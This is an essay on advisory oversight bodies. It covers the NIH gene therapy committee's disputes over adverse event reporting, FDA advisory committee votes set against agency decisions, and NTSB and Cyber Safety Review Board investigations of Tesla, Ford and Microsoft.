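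The working group proposed changing the order of the approvals. Researchers would send their plans to NIH and the local boards at the same time. If the NIH committee judged a trial novel, the local biosafety committee could not approve it until the NIH committee had discussed it in public and the researcher had replied. No trial covered by the guidelines could start without the biosafety committee's approval, so holding back that approval was enough to delay enrolment. The change needed no new statute, because NIH wrote the rules that biosafety committees followed.

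The researcher could still reject the advice, but would have to explain why in detail, in a public reply copied to the FDA and both local boards. A weak explanation would therefore reach three bodies that could each stop the trial. Requiring a reply seems better than giving the committee only a right to comment, at least for trials that it had classed as novel and had time to examine. The requirement would have done little for Gelsinger, whose trial the committee had reviewed years before.

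NIH adopted the rule on enrolment in an October 2000 revision of the guidelines, but the committee did not regain its veto. The Biotechnology Industry Organization described the revision as slight.

### Are adverse events trade secrets?

The working group could not agree on who should receive adverse event reports. Some members wanted only the FDA to receive them, because a second set of reports duplicated the FDA's work and confused researchers. Most wanted NIH to keep receiving its own. The law required the FDA to keep information about experimental drugs confidential, and anything it passed to NIH stayed confidential, so NIH could tell the public about a death only if it heard about it directly from the researcher. The FDA had even needed special permission from its commissioner to present its early findings on the Gelsinger case.

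NIH had already tried to settle the matter in November 1999. It proposed barring trade secrets and confidential commercial information from reports and making everything in them public, according to its letter summarising the proposal (NIH, 1999). Researchers would have to remove anything that identified a patient. Companies would no longer be able to stamp a whole report confidential, and would have to leave out any manufacturing method they wanted to protect.

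Industry representatives objected when the committee discussed the proposal that December. The Biotechnology Industry Organization proposed that companies voluntarily send NIH the urgent reports they already sent the FDA, but only after NIH had signed an agreement on how it would use the data. This would have given companies a say in the terms on which the committee saw safety data. Schering-Plough, a drug company, was willing to forward its urgent reports but wanted NIH to release nothing until the FDA and the committee had reviewed them.

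Several of the committee's own members had practical doubts. The FDA received 1,000 to 1,500 reports of serious events in gene therapy each year and employed about 30 medical officers who helped to review them, while the committee's members had other jobs. At a later meeting, Louise Markert of Duke University asked why researchers should urgently report complications that the consent form already mentioned. One answer is that a known complication may prove more common than expected, or appear at a lower dose.

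By the summer of 2000, the committee had dropped its demand for immediate notice of every serious event and asked only for those related to the therapy, according to BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000). In December, NIH proposed narrowing the category again, to serious events that were unexpected and possibly associated with the treatment. Researchers would report these on the FDA's deadlines of seven or 15 days, and other serious events could wait for an annual report. The change would spare researchers a lot of paperwork, but it would also leave them or their sponsors to decide first whether the therapy might have caused an event, which is hard to judge from a single case in a new field.

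NIH still insisted that adverse event reports be public, and the industry association objected mainly on legal grounds. It argued that the reports were confidential commercial information, which is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. A federal appeals court had protected records of this kind in August 1999. The association also argued that an official who released the reports would commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, and that the government would be taking private property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

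The association had a serious case on the exemption. NIH had answered that secrecy conflicted with its commitment to public access, but an agency's commitment can't override an exemption that Congress wrote. The other two arguments relied heavily on the same claim, that the reports were commercial secrets.

The association's practical examples are less persuasive. It warned that a competitor could use the reports to work out how many patients a company had enrolled, or the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The dose is commercially valuable because it is safety information. A rival that learns a dose is toxic can avoid giving it to its own volunteers. The FDA could pass on some warnings privately, and after Gelsinger's death it did contact the sponsors of similar trials. But people deciding whether to join a trial also needed to know the risks, and they had no access to the FDA's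 files.

The association's argument about raw data was stronger, and it cited Waxman's reading of the lung cancer trial as a warning. It also pointed out that some trials are blinded, so neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the treatment. If the press reported a death in such a trial, a small company might have to break the blinding to reassure its investors, which would ruin the study. The association proposed that government employees review the reports in confidence and publish quarterly summaries. This was a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but outside scientists could not have checked the summaries against the evidence. The same problem arises when AI companies redact outside evaluators' reports.

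The association also claimed that most sponsors believed they had to follow the NIH guidelines. But 652 events went unreported, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

In November 2001, NIH adopted the FDA's timetable for reporting adverse events, along with a safety board to look for patterns across trials. By then it was already posting online the summaries of adverse events it prepared for the committee's quarterly meetings, with basic details of each registered trial. Patients and outside researchers had much more information than in 1999, although the summaries contained less than the underlying reports.

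### The end of trial-by-trial review

More than a decade later, NIH paid the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to assess whether the committee still needed to review individual trials. *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) praises the committee for giving the public a forum on a controversial technology when few people understood it. But it concludes that much of the field was no longer new, and that many trials did not need special public review on top of ordinary review. The 1995 panel, named for the biologist Inder Verma, had used much the same reasoning, and Verma was also a member of the Institute of Medicine's 2014 committee.

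The Institute of Medicine wanted to keep public review. It advised NIH to consider a similar process for any research on human subjects that was too new and too uncertain in its risks for ordinary regulators to review adequately. Until that process existed, the institute said, the committee should review only exceptional gene therapy trials.

NIH narrowed the committee's reviews accordingly and ended them in 2019, leaving individual trials to the FDA and the local boards. It also renamed the committee and broadened its remit to advising on emerging biotechnologies, but the committee does not review individual trials in any field.

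## Prescription drugs: how often the FDA follows its advisory committees

The FDA has its own advisory committees, including one for gene therapy, and they usually get involved much later than the NIH committee did. By the time an FDA committee votes on whether the evidence for a new drug is good enough, the company has normally run its main trials and wants permission to sell the drug. The FDA's decisions usually match the committees' votes. They did so 78% of the time in one large study and 88% in another.

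Those figures suggest that the committees influence the FDA, but the two can agree for other reasons. The FDA also asks for their advice much less often than it used to.

### How a meeting works

The FDA decides whether to send a drug to a committee. It tends to call a meeting when a trial has an unusual design or measures benefit indirectly. Committee members are mainly physicians, researchers and statisticians, with others representing patients, consumers and industry. The agency can add temporary voting members who know the disease.

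Unlike a laboratory with an in-house genetic test, a drug company has to give the FDA its data, and FDA reviewers can reanalyse the results and inspect the trial's records. The company and the reviewers each prepare a briefing document before the advisory committee meets, then present their cases at the meeting. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, point out that these public meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. The committee doesn't need the power to compel data because the FDA already has it. But members still depend on what the two sides present, and they usually have a day or less to discuss it.

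A committee is in a difficult position when the company and the FDA disagree about what a trial found. In July 2026 a committee considered deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Capricor said its 106-patient trial had met its main goals, and the FDA said the trial had not. BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’* explains that they were using different versions of the statistical analysis plan, which sets out in advance how researchers will analyse a trial. The FDA used the version in place when the trial began. Capricor used the latest version and said the earlier one was an unsigned, incomplete draft. The committee voted 9–3 against approval.

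Patients, doctors and campaigners can speak at a public hearing during the meeting. Leah Rand of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues examined 1,481 testimonies from 161 of these meetings between 2015 and 2023. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, she says patients and their families made up 48% of speakers. Among those with experience of the drug, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it. Support was probably lower among everyone who took these drugs, and Rand suspects that people with bad experiences are missing from the hearings. Companies fly some patients to the meetings, and 43% of all speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, although the FDA doesn't require disclosure. The main opposition came from public health groups not tied to one disease, such as Public Citizen, whose speakers opposed approval 72% of the time.

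The committee then votes on questions that the FDA has written. A typical question asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the wording varies a lot and can affect the result. Members may also answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether AstraZeneca's trial of camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, had shown a clinically meaningful benefit, and the committee voted 6–3 that it had not. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, told McKenzie, in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, that panellists became fixated on whether patients lived longer, although both the company and the FDA had told them that the trial could not reliably answer that. ("Adcomm" means an advisory committee or its meeting.)

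### Two studies of votes and decisions

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined all FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015, on medical devices as well as drugs. Committees voted at 376 of these meetings, and the FDA's final action went against the recommendation in 22% of those cases, or about 83. The FDA was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of these disagreements and more lenient in the rest, which were about 21 meetings, or under 6% of the 376.

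This is reassuring to anyone who worries that the FDA allows products its own experts oppose, but the percentage makes the agency look slightly better than it should. The FDA can be more lenient than a committee only when the committee has recommended caution, so the 21 cases should be compared with the number of unfavourable votes rather than with all 376.

The later study allows that comparison for new drugs. Daval and colleagues used official minutes to classify 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021, then searched drug labels, approval records and company announcements for what the agency did next. Just over half the meetings included a vote on approving a new drug. Others dealt with new uses for existing drugs, safety measures or general scientific questions. After excluding ties, votes that a later vote superseded and actions they could not classify, the researchers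 compared 298 votes with FDA decisions. The agency had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%, by 30 November 2022.

For new drugs, Daval and colleagues also checked the position one year after each vote:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved after a vote in favour** | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| **Approved after a vote against** | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
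| **FDA decision matched the vote** | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| **Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter** | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The overall rate of agreement is nearly the same in both columns, but the direction of the disagreements reverses. At one year the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, much as Zhang and colleagues found. Daval and colleagues say the earlier research also followed decisions for only a year. With more time, the FDA approved most of the drugs it had been slow to approve after a favourable vote, and a third of the drugs the committees had voted against.

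Neither column is correct for every drug. A drug still waiting after a year may only be late. A drug approved long after a negative vote may have better evidence by then, and the median gap between vote and approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. For example, the committee voted to wait for trial results on pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, and the FDA approved it after the results arrived. Counting this new decision on new data as a defeat for the committee would be misleading. The committee also voted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results were available.

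The FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 new drugs that its advisory committees voted against. It held a second committee vote on only six of the 26 before approving them, and all six votes were favourable.

The method has weaknesses, most of which Daval and colleagues acknowledge. If a committee voted on several questions and answered at least one favourably, the researchers counted the overall result as favourable. They also could not systematically compare the use the committee had endorsed with the use the FDA approved, so they might have recorded agreement if a committee supported a drug only for the sickest patients and the FDA approved it for everyone.

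### Agreement and influence

The 88% match is high partly because both the committees and the FDA favour most drugs. In the right-hand column of the table, the committees favoured 147 of 207 drugs and the FDA approved 162. If the FDA had picked its 162 approvals at random, it would still have matched the committees about 62% of the time. The actual match is well above that, so votes and decisions are clearly connected, but this doesn't show which one caused the other.

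The committee and the agency look at the same trials, so both will probably favour a drug that works well and has mild side effects. In such cases, the agency would probably have made the same decision without the committee. Members also read the FDA reviewers' opinion before they vote, so the agency may influence the committee too. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA and its committees disagreed more often when committee members were divided. This could mean that a near-unanimous vote is harder for the agency to ignore, or only that experts inside and outside the agency tend to agree when the evidence is clear.

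The FDA also controls which cases the committees see and what it asks about them. Daval and colleagues say it may organise meetings to favour the decision it already wants. Their counts can't be used to test this, and the FDA's critics in 2026 disagreed about how well it worked. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, complained in BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* that the voting question showed an "ulterior motive" to stop her company's therapy. She had an interest in the result. The next day, the same committee rejected FDA reviewers' position on another product.

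That product was Tudriqev, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into the tumours of patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Its maker, Replimune, tested it with an approved cancer drug and without a comparison group, so reviewers couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the virus. The FDA had rejected it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. At the committee meeting on 30 July 2026, an FDA official called the survival data "not interpretable". BioSpace's *Replimune overcomes ‘messy data’ to secure positive adcomm vote for melanoma therapy* reports that the committee still voted 10–3 in favour, though some who voted yes had serious doubts about the trial.

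The FDA's primary reviewers still wanted to reject Replimune's melanoma drug. A senior official overruled them and approved it on 6 August, in a memo that cited the committee's input, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*. This is much better evidence of influence than any agreement rate, because the reviewers' opposition was on record before the vote. It isn't conclusive, because the agency's leadership had changed since the first two rejections and the new leaders were already reversing other decisions. The official might have approved the drug anyway and used the vote to justify it. Replimune had also presented new survival data in May.

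The approval doesn't show that the committee was right. About a quarter of the 91 patients evaluated responded to the treatment, according to the FDA (2026). Replimune must confirm the benefit in a larger trial, whose first main results are due in September 2030.

The FDA's rejection of Capricor's therapy in November 2026 was only loosely connected to its advisory committee's July vote, though a tally would count it as the agency following its advisers. The vote followed a discussion mainly about the therapy's effect on the heart. According to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*, the company then asked for approval to treat weakness in the arms instead. The FDA also said that an inspection, which the committee had no power to carry out, had found serious problems with the integrity of the trial data. Capricor denies the allegations and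 is hiring a law firm to investigate them. It also says, in BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*, that the FDA admitted an error in its public statement, which had referred to a letter the company never received.

### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and a committee concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. It later said that fuller data showed a slower decline in patients on the high dose in one trial but not the other.

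In November 2020 the FDA asked its neurology committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, as long as the company confirms the benefit later. The measure here was the reduction in plaque. The FDA had sought the committee's advice on a different question and had not asked whether the reduction in plaque was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

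Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, later co-authored the study by Daval and colleagues. Readers may want to consider his resignation when weighing that study's criticism of the FDA, although the study's counts rely on public records that others can check.

Aducanumab sold poorly. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for Americans over 65, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop developing and selling it and move resources to other Alzheimer's treatments. The advisory committee had been unable to keep aducanumab off the market, but Medicare's refusal to pay for it outside trials had much the same effect for most patients.

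### Fewer drugs go to a committee

The committees have lost more influence because the FDA consults them less often than because it overrules their votes. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study they cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agreement rate stayed fairly steady throughout this period, but it covers only the drugs on which the FDA asked for a vote, so it can remain stable even when the committees lose much of their influence.

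Some of the decline may be harmless. Meetings take a lot of time and money to prepare, and the FDA may have decided to save them for the hardest cases. Daval and colleagues doubt that the pandemic's disruption of the agency's work explains much of the decline, since the FDA could easily hold meetings online.

The FDA is harder to excuse when it does not consult a committee that it expects to disagree. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. The FDA authorised the dose a few months later without asking the committee again. The scoping review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the study by Daval and colleagues as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. The pattern fits this interpretation,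 but counts of meetings are weak evidence of motive. In some cases, such as pembrolizumab, new data may have made a second meeting seem unnecessary.

### Meetings stop and restart, 2025–2026

The FDA used committees for individual drugs less often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies of seven meetings that year, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. Jefferies must be using a narrower definition than Daval and colleagues, because it counted only five meetings in 2020, while they counted 18.

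By the same count, the FDA went against the committee in three of the seven cases, or 43%, up from 16% in 2020–2024. It approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after negative votes and rejected another product, SI-6603, after a positive one. Seven cases are weak evidence that the agency's attitude changed. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, a year with seven meetings would still produce three or more disagreements about 9% of the time.

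In April 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, restricted drug company employees from serving on the agency's advisory committees, to reduce conflicts of interest. That September, George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because they were redundant and created a great deal of work for the company and the agency. He later appeared to retreat from this, and left in November.

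The conflict-of-interest argument supports choosing members carefully, but not holding fewer meetings. Zhang and colleagues found no association between advisers' conflicts and disagreement with the agency, although conflicts could still have affected votes where the committee and the agency agreed. Tidmarsh's argument is better, because if the FDA's decision matches the vote nearly nine times in ten, most meetings probably don't change the outcome.

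Defenders of the committees reply that changing the outcome is only part of the committees' purpose. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told McKenzie's publication, BioSpace, that people who think the FDA got a decision wrong can often consult a committee transcript to see how it weighed the evidence. They have much less to examine after a private review. The Tudriqev case also weakens the claim that meetings are redundant, because the agency's reviewers and its outside experts reached opposite conclusions.

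The FDA held no advisory committee meetings on drug applications between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Staffing problems may also help explain this gap. The drug centre had five heads in 16 months, and a hiring freeze in 2025 kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for at least one cancer meeting.

In the summer of 2025 the FDA also tried a different format, convening ad hoc expert panels on antidepressant use during pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics said that both panels were one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the non-profit National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion". Rand likewise saw apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" in panels on topics that the administration favoured. A panel whose members already agree with the agency can explain its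 policy to the public, but is of little use for finding mistakes in that policy.

Regular meetings resumed as Makary and other senior officials left in the spring of 2026. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings. But the committee that considered Tudriqev and deramiocel had only four standing members shortly before it met. The FDA could name the rest until two days before the meeting, so it had wide discretion over who voted.

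More meetings do not necessarily mean more independent advice. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. The recommendation suited Health Secretary Kennedy's agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before, according to RAPS's trade newsletter *This Week at FDA*.

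On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) called its committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. Candidates for voting seats had until 30 November to qualify for first consideration, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that Brenner would again lead the agency. How often the new members meet will depend largely on her and whoever succeeds her.

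## Accident investigators with and without subpoena power: Tesla and Microsoft

When an FDA committee meets, the agency already has the company's data. Accident investigators start with a wrecked car or a breached network and must get much of their evidence from a company that may be partly to blame. Two American boards have done this without the power to make a company change its product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel evidence, but the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks from 2022 until the government dismissed its members in January 2025, depended on cooperation.

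In these two cases, the power to compel evidence did not give the NTSB more influence over products than the cyber board, which lacked that power. Tesla went at least four years without answering the NTSB's recommendations on its driver-assistance system, while Microsoft promised to carry out everything the cyber board recommended.

### How the NTSB gets evidence

Congress charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, as the NTSB (2026) explained in a letter to Ford. If a company disobeys an NTSB subpoena, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it.

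The NTSB gets much of its evidence through a more cooperative arrangement, the party system, in which it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to lend it technical experts. After a Ford hit a stationary car in San Antonio in 2024, for example, the NTSB named Ford and the city's police department as parties. The experts work under the NTSB's investigators and help them read the data. Parties may propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and its board members decide the probable cause. The rules exclude lawyers and insurers, and the parties agree not to publish evidence without the NTSB's consent.

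Party status in an NTSB investigation gives a manufacturer a role in investigating itself, a role the families of the dead don't have. The NTSB accepts this conflict of interest because a company's engineers are often the only people who can interpret its data. It can also remove a party, as it did in April 2018, when it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published its own account of the driver's behaviour. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigation continued without Tesla as a party, since the NTSB can subpoena a company whether or not it is one.

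Investigators with subpoena power still can't obtain data that was never recorded. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers the San Antonio crash and another in Philadelphia eight days later. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph. The crashes killed three people. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and the data the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds before the collision.

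Investigators needed Ford's help to read even this data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, the NTSB could not have established whether BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB contacted it about a month after that crash.

No federal rule required Ford to record how BlueCruise was operating. In 2017, the NTSB had asked the Department of Transportation and its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to address this problem. They did little, and in 2026 the NTSB closed those recommendations, classifying the response as unacceptable, and issued a more detailed one. The NTSB can demand any records a carmaker holds, but until NHTSA writes a rule requiring such data, the carmaker decides what its cars record.

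### Requests for a reply and public grades

The NTSB ended its letter to Ford by saying that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". Unlike the Secretary of Transportation, Ford had no legal duty to meet the deadline. The company had said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). It also pointed out that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

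According to the letter, the NTSB keeps all correspondence about its recommendations open to the public and treats a reply marked confidential as no reply. This rule is sensible for a body that exerts pressure mainly through publicity, though it may discourage a company from explaining a technical difficulty in detail.

Recipients of NTSB recommendations care enough about the board's grades to ask for good ones. In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) asked for a grade of "Open, Acceptable Response" on a recommendation about testing collision-avoidance systems, citing research it was still doing.

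The NTSB has long reported that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure covers all kinds of transport and many recipients besides manufacturers, so it is weak evidence of how a carmaker will respond to advice on its software. The NTSB's grades can also make a response look better than it was. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, meaning systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2026 it closed this recommendation as "Acceptable Action/Superseded" and issued another asking for much the same requirement, because NHTSA still had not imposed one. If the NTSB counts such closures as favourable, its figure includes some recommendations that led to no change in cars.

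Even a statute may not be enough to get a recommendation carried out. The NTSB recommended technology in new cars to stop drunk people from driving them. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule on impaired driving by November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline, and by March 2026 its plan for that November was only to finish analysing comments on an early notice.

### Two recommendations to six carmakers

The dispute with Tesla began with a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB established from the car's data that Autopilot's cruise control and automatic steering were both on.

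The NTSB thought that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash. Tesla had built the system for certain kinds of road but let drivers use it on others. Autopilot judged drivers' attention mainly by whether they touched the steering wheel, which they could do without watching the road. Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying, "System safeguards were lacking." Tesla replied publicly that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and cited a government study.

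Tesla's reply did not address the NTSB's point, because a system could reduce crashes overall and still be safer if it did not operate on unsuitable roads. The overall benefit is also uncertain. The NTSB's 2026 report cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on Nissan and BMW cars, which found that partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what warnings and automatic braking achieved. The study did not include Teslas.

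In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo prevent drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for, and find a better way to tell whether the driver was paying attention.

Five of the companies replied and described what they were doing, according to IndustryWeek. Tesla did not officially respond. The replies show that a carmaker could answer without much difficulty, but they are not evidence of adoption.

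More people died in Teslas on Autopilot. In March 2018 a Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, killing its driver. The NTSB listed driver distraction, poor monitoring of drivers and weak federal oversight among the safety issues. A year later a Model 3 drove under a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash much like the one near Williston. After the Mountain View investigation the NTSB made nine new recommendations, according to CollisionWeek (2020). One asked NHTSA, which can order a recall, to find out whether Autopilot's limitations and foreseeable misuse made Teslas unreasonably dangerous.

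In October 2021 the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reports that she said Tesla had still not responded to the 2017 recommendations. She also criticised the company for letting customers test its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had contributed to three fatal crashes.

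Despite its silence, Tesla had begun in May 2021 to use a camera inside some cars to detect inattentive drivers, which partly addressed the recommendation on monitoring. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the NTSB had influenced this decision, and Tesla had not explained why it still let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for.

### The regulator's recall

NHTSA had opened its own investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked police and fire vehicles. The investigation covered 765,000 cars and began with 12 crashes that had injured at least 17 people and killed one. The agency sent Tesla an 11-page demand for information, including how Autopilot detected emergency vehicles and checked the driver's attention. Krisher reports that Tesla sent a partial response by the deadline and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential. Tesla thus responded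 to NHTSA, which could penalise it, but not to the NTSB's letters.

In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million vehicles, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. It carried out the recall through a software update that gave drivers more prominent warnings and more checks on their attention. NHTSA said it was responding to the crashes involving emergency vehicles, so CBT News oversimplifies when it credits the NTSB's investigations with leading to the recall. But the NTSB had asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot the year before NHTSA began doing so, and it rates NHTSA's response to that request as acceptable.

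The recall did not do everything the NTSB had recommended. Drivers could still use automatic steering outside the highways Tesla intended it for, although the car monitored them more closely there. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued.

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the agency's 2017 recommendations nine years later. It gives no closing date for the recommendation on monitoring drivers. A note beside the recommendation on limiting where the systems work records a closure in September 2024, but the note seems to refer to a companion recommendation, which asked trade associations to pass the message on to their members.

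NHTSA has raised an investigation of Tesla's newer software, which covers crashes in fog and other poor visibility, to a level that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The NTSB, however, has published evidence in Tesla's favour. In June 2026 a Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, at over 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. People had more reason to believe this from the NTSB than they would have had from Tesla.

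### A cyber board of volunteers

For decades, security specialists had wanted an equivalent of the NTSB for computer networks. After Russian intelligence hacked SolarWinds, an American software company, and used its product to get into federal agencies, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in May 2021 to set up something similar, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It began work in early 2022.

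The new board had few of the NTSB's resources. According to ProPublica, its 15 members were unpaid and all had other jobs, eight in government agencies and seven in the private sector. Rob Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. It had no full-time staff or dedicated budget. Only Congress could have given it money or subpoena power, because a president can't grant either by executive order.

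| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| **Evidence** | Subpoenas, plus technical help from parties | Whatever companies agreed to supply |
| **Who does the work** | Full-time investigators | Part-time members, with support from DHS |
| **Role of industry experts** | Assist the investigation but do not vote | Sit on the board and vote |
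| **Power over products** | None | None |

Tarah Wheeler, a security executive who had co-written a Harvard report on how to design such a board, told ProPublica that the government had adopted none of the report's recommendations. Even so, she was surprised that it had managed to create a board at all.

### The SolarWinds review that never happened

Biden ordered the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board never reviewed it. DHS instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, software that millions of computers use. The board published 19 recommendations on Log4j in July 2022. Its next report was on Lapsus$, a hacking group that had broken into large companies with simple methods.

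Silvers said that government and industry had already studied the attack closely and that the board should work where it could learn more. But ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had known about a flaw the Russian hackers used in one of its products and had refused to fix it. None of the earlier studies had identified or interviewed the Microsoft whistleblower who revealed this. Microsoft did not dispute his account and said it takes every security issue seriously.

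The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first found that DHS had not carried out the president's instruction. DHS objected that the Log4j report had mentioned SolarWinds, that other officials had studied the attack, and that the order's 90-day deadline had been impossible to meet. The auditors then marked the task as "fully implemented", although nobody had done the review the president ordered. They relied partly on a separate, secret review by the National Security Council, which they had not read, though they had interviewed people who worked on it.

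Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the board, most of whose members were government officials, had avoided SolarWinds because a review would have had to document serious negligence by the government. He offered no direct evidence for this. He also thought real oversight might have prevented the next big attack on Microsoft, but DHS disagreed because the two hacks worked differently. Subpoena power would not have helped in either case unless the board had also been free to choose what to investigate. Microsoft had not refused to cooperate with a SolarWinds review, because the board never began one.

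### What Microsoft told the board, and what nobody knew

In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, and read the messages of senior American officials. They had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in, which let them forge those certificates. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. State Department staff noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

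The board reviewed the attack over the following months. Microsoft met with the board, answered its questions and shared the results of an internal investigation, and the board acknowledged in its report that the company had cooperated fully. In September 2023, Microsoft had written publicly that the attackers probably obtained the key from data saved after a computer crash. It told the board in November that this explanation was wrong, but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

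Nobody has established how or when the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had considered dozens of possibilities without finding proof of any. A subpoena would probably not have settled the question, because Microsoft did not seem to know the answer and no longer had some of the logs that might have contained it. But the board could not be certain of this, because it could not force Microsoft to hand over anything the company had chosen not to mention.

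The board still had enough to write a severe report, which the government published in the spring of 2024. It concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened". *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) quotes a passage in which the board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said that the company had relied on a customer to detect the theft of its "cryptographic crown jewels".

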